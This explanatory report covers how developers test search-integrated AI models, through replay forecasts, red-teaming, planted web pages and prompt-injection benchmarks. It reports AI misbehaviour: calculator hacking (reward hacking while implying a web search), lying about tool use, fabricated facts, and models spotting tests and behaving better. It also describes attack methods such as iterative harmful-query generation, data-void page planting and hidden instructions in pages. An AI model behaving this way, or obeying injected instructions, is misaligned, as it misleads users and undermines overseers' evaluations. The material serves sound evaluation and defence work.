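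Across all the releases, the forecasts of how often these rare behaviors would occur were off by a median factor of 1.5. Many of the rates barely changed between models, so a tester could have come close by copying the old ones. For GPT-5.4, the paper's rates give a median error factor of about 1.47 for the simulation and 1.53 for the assumption that the rates would not change.

The table gives six of the 20 categories, chosen to show both good and bad forecasts. Rates are per 100,000 answers. "Confirmation hacking" means asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task, and "emotional reliance" means encouraging unhealthy dependence on the chatbot.

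| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of forecast | Error if unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
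| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the simulation's forecast was off by only 4%. A developer who saw that forecast before release could have investigated the cause of the increase.

Even so, the simulation did not forecast better overall than assuming unchanged rates. The main test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts. For a forecast rate p, with K cases in N answers, the score is −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N, and lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. This average depends heavily on a few common behaviors. Without the fabricated-facts category, the simulation would have scored better on average, so the result is weak evidence that the method has no value. But OpenAI's own planned test did not support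 the claim that simulation is better than copying the old rates.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. However, the old rate was bound to do badly in those 11 categories, because they were selected for being far from it. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change. The simulation usually got the direction of change right, which is better evidence for a release decision because assuming unchanged rates predicts no direction.

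The researchers report two corrections that weakened their results against Challenging Prompts. Their April forecasts of actual rates initially beat those from Challenging Prompts in 8 of 9 categories, but fixing an error in how they had calculated the baseline reduced this to 6 of 9. They also corrected a copying error in an old rate that had favored their method.

### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic and behaves as though it had searched the web. OpenAI first saw this in GPT-5.1 and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn credit in training without doing what its developers wanted. The answer may well be right, but a user who thinks the model searched the web will probably trust it more than an answer from memory, even though the model consulted no source.

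Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release if they had been running it. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misconduct they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. The result is encouraging because nobody had to think of the behavior in advance. But it is a single success on a fairly common behavior, and the researchers already knew what was there to find.

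For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 in 100,000 answers. Instead, the rate roughly tripled to 35.2, or about one answer in 2,800.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the prefixes matched those in real use, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the replay. They concluded the replay caused most of the largest errors, including this one. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the replay's main fault was generating answers with different software from the live product's, a problem they say they have since fixed.

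To allow for this problem, OpenAI based its GPT-5.6 forecasts on a comparison of two simulations. It replayed the same kind of conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a flaw in the replay would affect both and largely cancel out. It found no calculator hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol and about 30% fewer false claims of completed work than with GPT-5.5. When it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misconduct.

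These checks don't replace a comparison with what happens after release. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. GPT-5.4 is therefore the only release in these reports for which OpenAI tested its forecasts blind, and the forecast for calculator hacking was badly wrong. A developer should be careful with a forecast of zero until the improved method has passed a similar test.

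The forecast and the later rate can match closely even if both are wrong, because the same grading model produces both. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, that would add 10 in 100,000 to each rate. That is more than OpenAI's entire forecast for harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was 8.6 in 100,000. Shared false alarms also make the two rates more similar, so a grader that makes more of these errors can make a forecast look more accurate.

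### Replaying answers that depend on search

The study shows that replaying conversations is practical, but it is harder with a search-integrated language model because the model's answer depends on web pages that may have changed since the user asked. OpenAI mentions web searches as an example of a tool that relies on constantly changing resources.

Suppose a user asked on election night who was winning, and a tester replays the question a month later. If the new model searches the live web, it will find the final result and won't have to deal with the partial and conflicting reports that made the question hard on election night. The tester could instead give the model the pages that the old model retrieved. This works only if the new model sends the same searches, and even small edits to a query can change the sources that Google returns. A company with its own search index could keep a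 dated copy and let the new model search that, although storing enough of the web would be expensive.

Another option is to have a language model simulate the search results. Williams and colleagues tried this for coding, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They replaced the real tools with a language model that imitated the tools' replies. Another model was then shown pairs of real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one. When the simulator had little information, the other model picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from the date of the session, examples of past tool replies, and read-only access to some services.

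This success may not carry over to search. A program usually does the same thing each time it runs, so having a copy of the code helps a lot in predicting its output. There is no similar way to work out what a new web search would have returned. In a data void, a model asked for realistic results might write a sensible page where the real web had only satire. This could have hidden the fault behind the answer about eating rocks.

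If a replay is unrealistic, the model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Replays of ordinary chat are hard to distinguish from real conversations. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replays as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests. The replays of coding work for GPT-6 Astra were less convincing. In 9.6% of them, OpenAI found signs in Astra's reasoning that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Astra's higher rate may reflect the model more than the replay, since the original sessions came from several models. But the problem seems to be growing. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

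Old conversations also can't contain uses that a new product will invite. Logs of ordinary search would have been a poor guide to the much longer queries people put to Google's AI Mode, and the rush of strange questions after the launch of AI Overviews was a response to the product. Williams and colleagues got good results when one chat model replaced a similar one, but they caution that this doesn't show the method can cope with a sudden change in a model's capabilities. The rates also shifted while a single model was in use. In the typical category, this variation was larger than the change between models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of it.

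None of the 20 categories measures whether an answer is true, which is the largest gap for search. The closest is fabricated facts, which covers only claims the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates they are false. It doesn't count a model that repeats an outdated article if nothing in its reasoning indicates the article is wrong. The simulation forecast even this narrow category poorly, predicting that the rate would halve when it rose by a fifth.

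The focus on misconduct is understandable, because a grading model can often recognize harassment by reading the answer, but it has to find out what is true to judge a factual claim. Factual errors are much more common than harassment, though. If an error affects several percent of answers, a few thousand replays would give a useful estimate, and people could check the sources. OpenAI says the method could be applied to any property of a model's answers, and its chart of GPT-5's factual errors used real prompts with browsing on. So a developer could forecast the rate of false answers this way and publish the result after release. OpenAI says the method is not useful for behavior rarer than about one message in 200,000.

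OpenAI's more recent forecasts have even less to do with search. Those in the safety and alignment sections of the GPT-6 Astra card cover only coding work by OpenAI employees. In replays of 54,218 tasks, Astra's behavior was seriously misaligned 34 times, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that these results do not directly measure safety for outside users.

### Replays with public conversations

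Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether a public collection could replace them. They used WildChat, gathered in 2023 and 2024 from people who let their anonymized chats be published in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last answer in 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the resulting rates with those in real ChatGPT use.

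Estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations. For a behavior that occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers, an estimate off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 24 or about 4. Such estimates are too rough to settle whether a rate is acceptable, but they can distinguish common problems from very rare ones. An outsider using WildChat to predict which of two models would do better on a particular behavior would be right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

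Outsiders face a second obstacle because OpenAI doesn't publish its models' full reasoning, which the graders used to identify misconduct. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the graders, the average error for the misconduct categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be chance. The error would surely grow more in some categories than in others, since a grader who can't see the reasoning has little way to tell a fabricated fact from an honest mistake.

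Truth and support are easier for an outsider to judge in this respect, because a grader can compare the answer with its sources without knowing what the model was thinking. But WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so they lack many current questions about news, prices and products. Search Arena's conversations would be a closer match because they are more recent and involve models that could search. But its users aren't typical of the public, so an outsider would first have to find out how well the conversations predict errors in a real product. Only the company that runs the product can supply the real error rate for that comparison.

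## Queries written to make the system fail

Conversations sampled from ordinary use contain few deliberate attempts to make a system fail. What makes a query adversarial is the aim of the person who writes it, who wants a false or harmful answer. What makes a query rare is only that few people ask it. A query can have either property without the other, which gives four combinations:

| | The user wants a good answer | The user wants a bad answer |
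|---|---|---|
| Common | How to keep cheese on a pizza | A trick prompt that thousands of people copy from social media |
| Rare | Where Pope John XIX was born | A new prompt that one tester invents to get past a filter |

"How many rocks should I eat?" can belong in different cells of this table at different times. Practically nobody asked it before May 2024, and the first person who did may have been curious, joking or testing. After the screenshots spread, people typed it hoping for a bad answer. Because the wording was the same, neither the system nor anyone reading Google's logs could have told these users apart. Testers can apply the definition because they know why they wrote a query, but nobody can use it to count adversarial queries in a log.

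The user's aim matters more for some failures than for others. Advice to eat rocks is wrong no matter who asks. But an accurate explanation of how a virus spreads may be useful to a nurse and dangerous to give to someone planning an attack, and both may ask the same question.

### What people try to get, and what search adds

Some people want help with something harmful, and a model with search can find and combine material it didn't learn in training. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a system that browses the web and carries out tasks. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave it ten difficult biology questions that depended mainly on searching the literature. The agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which exaggerates the gap. But the two performed about equally on tasks that needed little retrieval, so the improvement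 seems to come from searching and combining sources. SecureBio's testers also found the agent better at pointing them to obscure publications.

Other queries are meant to elicit a false statement about a person or an event. Search can supply a page containing the claim, and citing that page makes the answer look verified. A simple test is to ask a question with a false premise, since search tends to make models worse at rejecting such premises.

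An embarrassing answer is easier to get, because it doesn't have to be dangerous or even believable. When Google introduced AI Mode, it warned that users might get odd responses to unusual searches, and that the system might seem to take on a "persona" if prompted to. Search can supply the embarrassing material, as it did when Grok included a meme in its answer about its surname.

Some queries are written to uncover private facts about a person. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes this risk for deep research, a ChatGPT feature that runs many searches and writes a long report. The report can reveal far more than any one source by combining a person's address, relatives, interests and past activities, which may each appear on a different public page. Each page may be accurate and harmless, so neither fact-checking nor filtering individual pages would catch the problem.

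OpenAI trained deep research to refuse such requests and added a blocklist. It then tested these safeguards with 200 machine-written prompts and 55 written by hand. ChatGPT agent later refused 98.5% of tasks in a privacy-invasion test but passed only 93.2% of a harder set of conversations about personal data.

### How people carry out red-teaming

Red-teaming starts with choosing what to test and which harms to look for. For deep research, OpenAI asked outside testers to cover personal information, disallowed content, and regulated, dangerous or risky advice. The testers also tried general ways around the safeguards, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to overcome a model's refusals). For ChatGPT agent, human red-teamers concentrated on biological risk and on instructions hidden in web pages. Neither list includes false answers to ordinary questions, though OpenAI measured factual accuracy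 separately with benchmarks.

The scope also has to specify which version of the product the testers will use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that one model gave a harmful response to 5.3% of harmful requests through the API, where it had no instructions from Anthropic. The rate for the same model was 0.5% on Anthropic's chat site, where hidden instructions apply. Testers who used only the API would have found many faults that users of the site would seldom see. Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) states that the company red-teams both its models and its products.

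Developers then decide who should do the testing. Staff know the system but may share its designers' assumptions. Outside experts can recognize dangerous answers that a layperson would miss. For ChatGPT agent, two virologists spent about 10 hours looking for answers the system should have withheld, and seven other specialists spent three to five hours each testing a version without the usual refusals.

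Test teams also need speakers of many languages. Before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers who spoke 45 languages between them, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that two Chinese products, Doubao and Kimi, refused some sensitive English keywords but answered when the same words appeared in a polite question. The researchers suspect that the products' safety training was weaker in English. A team that tested only in Chinese could easily have missed this.

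Testers can explore freely or work on set tasks. Free exploration is better for finding risks that nobody had listed. One outside tester, for example, used deep research to find the social media accounts and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. Set tasks make it easier to compare systems. In a separate campaign on risky advice, such as help with planning an attack, testers wrote conversations that they considered unsafe and ranked the answers of several models, all with browsing on. They judged deep research safer than GPT-4o in 59% of comparisons, and safer than o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in 45%. These comparisons don't show whether any of the three models is safe enough.

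Testers need especially good records when a model uses search, because the web may change before they try to reproduce a failure. Besides the prompt and the answer, they need the date, the settings, the searches that the system ran and copies of the pages it read. Answers also vary between runs, so it helps to repeat the query a few times and note how often the failure comes back.

Someone then has to judge how serious each failure is. Anthropic rates jailbreaks for cyberattacks on four scales:

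- how much the jailbreak adds to what the attacker could already do
- how many different tasks it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

Reviewing the reported breaks can change a campaign's result. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent roughly 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy allowed what the model had done in all 11. In one, the model had found and patched a weakness. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that were each defensive or educational. Six of those ten produced no working attack, and the other four succeeded only because a weaker model supplied the crucial steps. The total is therefore 11 if it includes every reported break, 4 if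 it includes only working attacks, and 0 if it includes only violations of Anthropic's policy.

Developers can repair a failure by training the model further, changing its hidden instructions, or adding a filter. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Fable 5.1 sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping, even while discouraging it. Anthropic added instructions against this on its chat site before launch, which only partly solved the problem. Repairs can also make a system refuse too much, so testers need harmless requests as well. The model was much less likely to help with harmful requests on the chat site than through the API, but it also refused 0.34% of harmless requests there, compared with zero through the API. A developer who tested only harmful requests would miss this small increase in refusals.

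The last step is to test again. Before the release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI used software to search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without changes. The best one got past all the safeguards on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks before repairs and on none afterward. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the safeguards and found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

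These attacks concerned hacking rather than search, but the same lesson applies as with the liver-test queries that the Guardian reworded. Passing a retest shows that the developer has blocked one attack, but it is little evidence that similar ones are blocked. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with both jailbreaks from earlier rounds and new automated attacks, which is a better check than either alone.

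### When a model writes the queries

Human testers are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have models write the attacks. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations, a policy expert describes an imaginary user's character, goals and tactics, and a Claude model plays that user. In another Anthropic test, an attacking model can call the target up to 400 times. When a safeguard blocks the attacker, the attacker can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

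Ou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Goes Wrong*, built a method specifically for models with web search, to find queries that look harmless but lead the system to cite harmful pages. A model writes a query, the target answers it, and software checks the answer and the cited pages for harmful content. If the software finds no harmful page, a second model suggests how to improve the query and the first one rewrites it, for up to ten rounds.

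For queries meant to bring up harassment, raising the limit from one round to ten increased the success rate from 35% to 74%. Ou and colleagues then trained a model on queries that had worked, so that it would need fewer rewrites. Across all the subjects they tested, 80.5% of the trained model's queries succeeded, compared with 31.1% for the same kind of model without this training and 49.3% when the untrained model was given examples of successful queries. The trained model cost $1.50 per 100 queries, so a set of 1,500 would cost under $25, which a developer could afford to spend before every release.

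However, a model that learns from its successes may keep repeating them. If it finds one weakness and writes a thousand variations on it, the success rate will be high, but the developer will have learned of only one fault. Ou and colleagues tried to prevent this by setting quotas. They combined five kinds of harmful content with three ways of writing the query, and had the model write 100 queries for each of the 15 combinations.

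Researchers also measured variety with a score called self-BLEU, which is based on the share of each query's short word sequences that also appear in the other queries, averaged over the whole set. The score ranges from 0, when the queries have no words in common, to 1, when they are identical.

A simplified version counts only pairs of neighboring words. "How many rocks should I eat" has five such pairs, and three of them also appear in "how many stones should I eat", so the overlap is 0.6. "Daily serving of gravel" shares no pairs with either question, so it would count as completely different even though it tests for the same fault. Conversely, fifty questions that ask for the safe dose of fifty drugs look very repetitive, but each one depends on different pages and could fail for a different reason.

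Ou and colleagues' scores also conflict with their claim that the trained model produced the most varied queries. The trained model's self-BLEU was 0.59, compared with 0.45 for the untrained model and 0.75 for the model with examples. Lower scores mean more variety, so the untrained model's queries were the most varied. Even if higher scores meant more variety, the trained model would still come second. Training seems to have made the attacks more successful but also more alike.

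Testers can measure variety better by comparing the meanings of queries instead of their words, with the same technique that dense retrievers use. This would place gravel near rocks, but it still measures the variety of the queries, not of the faults. To measure the variety of faults, someone has to sort the failures by cause, such as misread satire, missing sources or a filter that didn't trigger, and count the groups. A universal jailbreak that works on 100 requests then counts as one fault. Similarly, Anthropic's new test of online influence campaigns has 160 conversations but only 16 scenarios, and the number of scenarios is a better measure of how much the test covers.

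### What risk-inducing queries brought up

Luo and colleagues tested seven AI search products, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot and Grok. They started with about 24,000 web addresses that security services had listed as malicious, most of them reported as phishing (imitating a real site to steal passwords or money). After they discarded sites that were offline or unsuitable and checked the rest by hand, 325 remained. For each site, GPT-4o picked five keywords from the page's title, headings and description. The researchers queried every product with a random sample of 100 keyword lists, and people checked the links in the answers.

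At least one malicious site appeared in 337 of the 700 responses (48%, although the paper's introduction gives 47%). In 100 of these, the site appeared only in the list of sources the product had consulted. In another 68, the answer cited the site but warned about it or identified the genuine one. The other 169 responses, 24% of the total, cited a malicious site without doing either. The number of such responses per 100 ranged from 10 for Doubao and 12 for ChatGPT Search to 41 for Grok.

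The researchers also had GPT-4o turn each keyword list into a natural question. They conclude that the natural questions were generally safer, and the share of responses with any malicious site fell from 48% to 44%. But the number of responses that cited a malicious site without a warning barely changed, from 169 to 165. ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, TextCortex and Copilot gave fewer such responses, while Grok, Doubao and Kimi gave more.

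Luo and colleagues call their queries mostly benign, and someone who wanted to install a cryptocurrency wallet could easily type one of them. The queries are adversarial only because the testers chose them to lead to dangerous sites. The 48% therefore applies to searches that match the keywords of a known malicious site. Nobody knows how common those searches are, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often users encounter malicious links.

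Ou and colleagues went further by having a model write and improve the queries. They tested two search versions of GPT-4o and two of Google's Gemini models with 1,500 queries on harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and ran each query three times. The queries had an 80.5% success rate, compared with 11.6% for the best of four older sets of attack prompts, none of them designed for search. The researchers collected their training examples by attacking GPT-4o, but the queries also worked on the Gemini models, which did slightly worse on average than the GPT-4o versions.

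In about three-quarters of the successful cases, or 60% of all the queries, the answer was harmless and only a cited page was harmful. A tester who read only the answers would have passed all of these. Filtering the queries wouldn't have helped much either, because three filters together flagged only 23.6% of them.

The 80.5% is probably too high, however. Two automated filters judged the pages, and a query counted as a success if either filter flagged a page. If a filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless pages, an answer that cites ten such pages has a 40% chance of having at least one flagged (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Ordinary queries on the same subjects would have shown how often this happens, but the main experiment included none. A filter might also flag a news report about a violent crime, though it would be odd to call a link to that report a safety failure. Luo and colleagues' results are easier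 to interpret because people confirmed that the sites were malicious. Both studies used products and models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better or worse.

### Whether red-teaming proves anything

One criticism of red-teaming in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, a 2024 paper by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, is that the practice has no common standards. The system cards support this criticism. OpenAI lists the risk areas tested for deep research but not how many hours the outside testers worked. For ChatGPT agent, it gives the biology experts' hours but withholds details of the attacks that used hidden instructions, to avoid helping future attackers. Anthropic gives hours and requests for one outside company but only the number of prompts for another. The safety scores in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* come from automated tests,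 not red-teaming. Readers can't tell from these documents which company tested most thoroughly.

In *SAFESEARCH*, a study of unreliable pages in search results, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of OpenAI's work on deep research, arguing that testing by in-house experts lacks transparency and is hard to scale up. They also object that writing risky queries, as in the methods of Luo and Ou, can be an inefficient use of money and covers few kinds of risk. The cost objection looks weak at $1.50 per 100 queries, but the coverage objection is fair, because Ou and colleagues' filters screen for offensive or dangerous content and would pass a page that gives the wrong dose of a drug in neutral language.

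The other complaint is that red-teaming yields no failure rate. Trajectory Labs found 11 possible breaks in 6,500 requests, or 0.17%, but that percentage isn't a meaningful failure rate. The testers changed their approach after each refusal, so the requests weren't independent, and the testers were looking for failures that most users would never try to cause. A more skilled team could have found more breaks with fewer requests, which would have raised the percentage for the same model.

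Defenders of red-teaming reply that it is meant to find failures, not to measure how often they occur. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists discovering new risks and looking for ways around existing safeguards among the purposes of red-teaming. For instance, testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. One recording is enough to show that this can happen, and a developer can start fixing it without knowing how often it does.

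This is a good answer to the complaint about rates, but it doesn't excuse the lack of standards. A campaign that finds nothing is reassuring only if readers know who took part, how long they tried and what access they had. Ten hours of failed attacks are much less reassuring than a month of them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let outside testers see how its safeguards had classified each request, which real attackers can't see. Failed attacks by testers with this access are more informative, and every report could include such details.

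Once red-teamers find a new kind of failure, the developer can look for it in replays of a sample of ordinary conversations and estimate how often users will run into it by accident. Estimates for deliberate attacks are much less reliable, because their frequency depends on what people decide to try and can change quickly, as it did with the rocks question.

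## False and hostile web pages in the search results

A search-integrated language model can give a false or harmful answer to an innocent question if it retrieves a bad page. Dong and colleagues describe a software developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from a scam page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The code exposed his private key, which works like a password, and he lost about $2,500.

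### Kinds of bad page

| Kind of page | Why someone published it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality page | To attract clicks and show advertisements | A thin article about a medicine on a "content farm" |
| Satire or honest error | To amuse or inform people | *The Onion*'s article about eating rocks |
| Promotion | To sell something | A company's list of the ten best products, with its own at the top |
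| Planted misinformation | To make people believe something false | An invented news report about deserting soldiers |
| Indirect prompt injection | To give orders to the model that reads the page | Hidden text telling the model to recommend a certain product |

Each kind of page calls for a different skill. Satire usually contains clues that a careful reader can spot, but someone who plants a false page tries to leave none, so the model has to look for independent confirmation. A promotional page may mislead by what it omits, even if everything on it is true. A model has to treat the text of a page as information, never as a command, to resist hidden instructions.

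Testers need to vary the web pages as well as the queries, because tests that vary only the queries miss many of these faults. For example, one question in Dong and colleagues' study is which antivirus software best protects Windows 11. The question is neither rare nor adversarial, so nothing in it should trigger a query filter, and the safety of the answer depends on which pages the search returns that day.

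### Planting pages on the live web

In 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He invented a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he recalled that Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking within 24 hours. During that interview, the host searched Google for the best traffic cops at Hula-Hooping, and the AI Overview described officers Germain had made up for a second fake article.

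A reporter at Business Insider then published a rival article that ranked her first in hot dog eating, but it didn't displace Germain's. Germain thinks his version had an advantage because the BBC and several blogs had repeated it, even though the BBC's report said the story was untrue. He also found companies using the same trick on questions about health and personal finance.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested how often the trick works by repeating it with 56 topics. For each, they wrote a harmless false claim, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red. They checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about it, then had a model turn the claim into a page of 700 to 1,000 words, which they put online. Finally, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro short questions containing the key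 terms, in a neutral, excited or skeptical tone.

The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers. In nearly all of these, the model used the page's content and linked to it. The models attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they used, so about 22% of all answers passed on planted content without a warning.

Getting the page indexed made a large difference. The researchers put 20 pages on a website more than six years old and 21 on new websites that they submitted to Google manually. They put the other 15 on new websites and waited for search engines to find them. The first two groups together had a success rate of 42.3%. If every subject had the same number of questions, those 41 pages account for nearly all of the 31% average, so the other 15 almost never appeared.

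A skeptical tone helped only slightly, so a user who is suspicious enough to ask whether something is plausible gets little extra protection. The researchers found no large differences between the three products, though they couldn't rule out smaller ones.

The 31% figure applies to subjects with almost no other coverage and to questions that use the attacker's own terms. In one exception, Guerra and colleagues attached a nonsensical claim to a heavily reported story, the Epstein files, and the planted page appeared in 11.1% of answers. This result covers only one subject, but it fits the expectation that a false page is less likely to appear in answers when it competes with many others.

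Guerra and colleagues also used BrowseComp questions to examine which page features are associated with retrieval and citation by ChatGPT. The odds of retrieval were 2.3 times as high for pages with accurate technical terms and 2.1 times as high for pages with statistics near the top. These are correlations, but they suggest a weakness, because anyone can put invented statistics on a page.

### Testing with fake pages in a sandbox

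Publishing fake pages is slow, and strangers may read them. SafeSearch, the method that Dong and colleagues developed, avoids both problems by slipping a fake page into the results of a real search, where only the system under test can see it. It works as follows:

1. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, invents a realistic situation in which someone asks a harmless question and a bad page could lead to a harmful answer.
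2. The same model chooses the harm to aim for and the kind of website that could cause it. It then writes guidelines for the fake page and a checklist for recognizing the harm.
3. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, writes the page and makes it current for the day of the test.
4. Two filters remove unworkable cases. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answers the question with the fake page and without it. A case survives only if the harm appears with the page and doesn't appear without it.
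5. During the test, the software adds the fake page to the end of the genuine Google results, normally five.
6. GPT-4.1-mini applies the checklist to the answer. In a check of these verdicts, people agreed with more than 95%.

The researchers generated cases until they had kept 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, prompt injection and misinformation. This left 300 of about 2,600 cases. They then tested 17 models and three designs of search system, running each case three times.

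GPT-4.1-mini had the highest attack success rate, 90.5%, in the simplest design, which sends the user's exact words to Google and gives the results to the model. Its rate fell to 77.8% when it could choose its own searches, up to three. In a "deep research" design, which splits the question into parts and searches in several rounds, the rate was 57.4%.

The choice of model mattered even more. In the simplest design, the 17 models' rates ranged from 18.4% to 90.5% and averaged 63.1%. The safest combination was Claude Sonnet 4.5 choosing its own searches, at 4.6%.

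Much of the advantage of deep research came from running more searches. With a limit of nine, GPT-4.1-mini failed 74.3% of the time when it chose how many searches to run, but only 36.7% when the researchers made it use all nine. The deep research design failed 46.2% of the time under the same rule. However, the fake page appeared only in the first search, so every later search returned only genuine pages. If an attacker planted several pages, some could appear in later searches too, and extra searching might help less.

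Misinformation was the hardest risk to resist. In the simplest design, it succeeded 72.9% of the time on average, compared with 55.3% for prompt injection. This is probably because developers can train a model to ignore any instruction it finds in a page, but the model has to use claims from pages to answer queries.

Adding a warning about unreliable websites to the model's instructions did little to prevent attacks. Having GPT-4.1-mini screen the search results first cut successful attacks by about half, although it caught only 44.2% of the fake pages. Most of the pages it caught were not well disguised, and the researchers hadn't asked for them to be, so a determined attacker would probably get more pages past the screen.

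Users may not notice the harm. When models chose their own searches, a grading model rated how helpful their answers seemed, not whether they were true. The answers scored slightly higher with the fake page (92.2 out of 100) than without it (91.4).

### From a sandbox rate to a real one

Dong and colleagues warn that their success rates do not estimate how often deployed systems fail. Every case includes a bad page, while an ordinary search may return none. The filter also kept only cases in which the page had already misled Qwen3-8B, so the set is harder than a random collection of bad pages. The filter was strictest for prompt injection and harmful advice, where it kept about 7% of the generated cases.

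To estimate a real failure rate, a developer also needs to know how often bad pages reach the model. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 queries from imaginary users, then collected the top Google results. GPT-4.1 judged that 380 of the 8,933 results (4.3%) came from content farms or similar sites with low credibility, so at most 38% of the queries returned such a page. But a thin, advertisement-filled article is usually much less dangerous than a page written to cause a particular harm, so multiplying 38% by the sandbox rates would greatly exaggerate the risk.

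They also measured the effect of real search results by putting 1,000 yes-or-no health questions to Qwen3-8B with search off and then on. The model's answer changed in 46 cases. In most of them, its answer became more favorable to a risky treatment, often after it read an anecdotal blog. Some of the 46 changes may be due to chance, since models can change their answers between identical runs. Qwen3-8B is also small enough to run on a personal computer, so a leading product might do much better.

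The study left out commercial products because outsiders can't insert a page into their searches. Google or OpenAI could run the same test on its own system. The models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Newer results from Guerra and colleagues, on commercial models, show that a single planted page could still work in 2026.

### Instructions hidden in a page

A language model receives the user's request and the retrieved pages as text. If a page contains an instruction to ignore other sources and praise a certain product, the model may follow it as though the user had written it. The page's author can hide the instruction from people, for example by writing it in white on a white background.

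OpenAI tests its models against known attacks of this kind. One set arrives through "connectors", which link ChatGPT to outside services. Another uses stronger versions against search and function calls, which let the model operate other programs. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Connectors | Search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
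| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

If each score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, the failure rate for search and function calls fell from about 58% to 9%. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper version, scored 0.946, slightly better than Sol, and Luna scored 0.897.

This is a large improvement, but a score on known attacks doesn't predict the score on new ones. GPT-5.2 scored 0.971 on the connector attacks and 0.568 on the search set, although OpenAI writes that the two sets have largely the same format. A developer who had run only the connector attacks would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

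Dong and colleagues' results differ from OpenAI's in a similar way. None of their hidden instructions worked on GPT-5 when it chose its own searches, whereas OpenAI's attacks worked on its successor, GPT-5.1, more than half the time. The models and setups differ, but differences in attack strength probably explain much of the gap.

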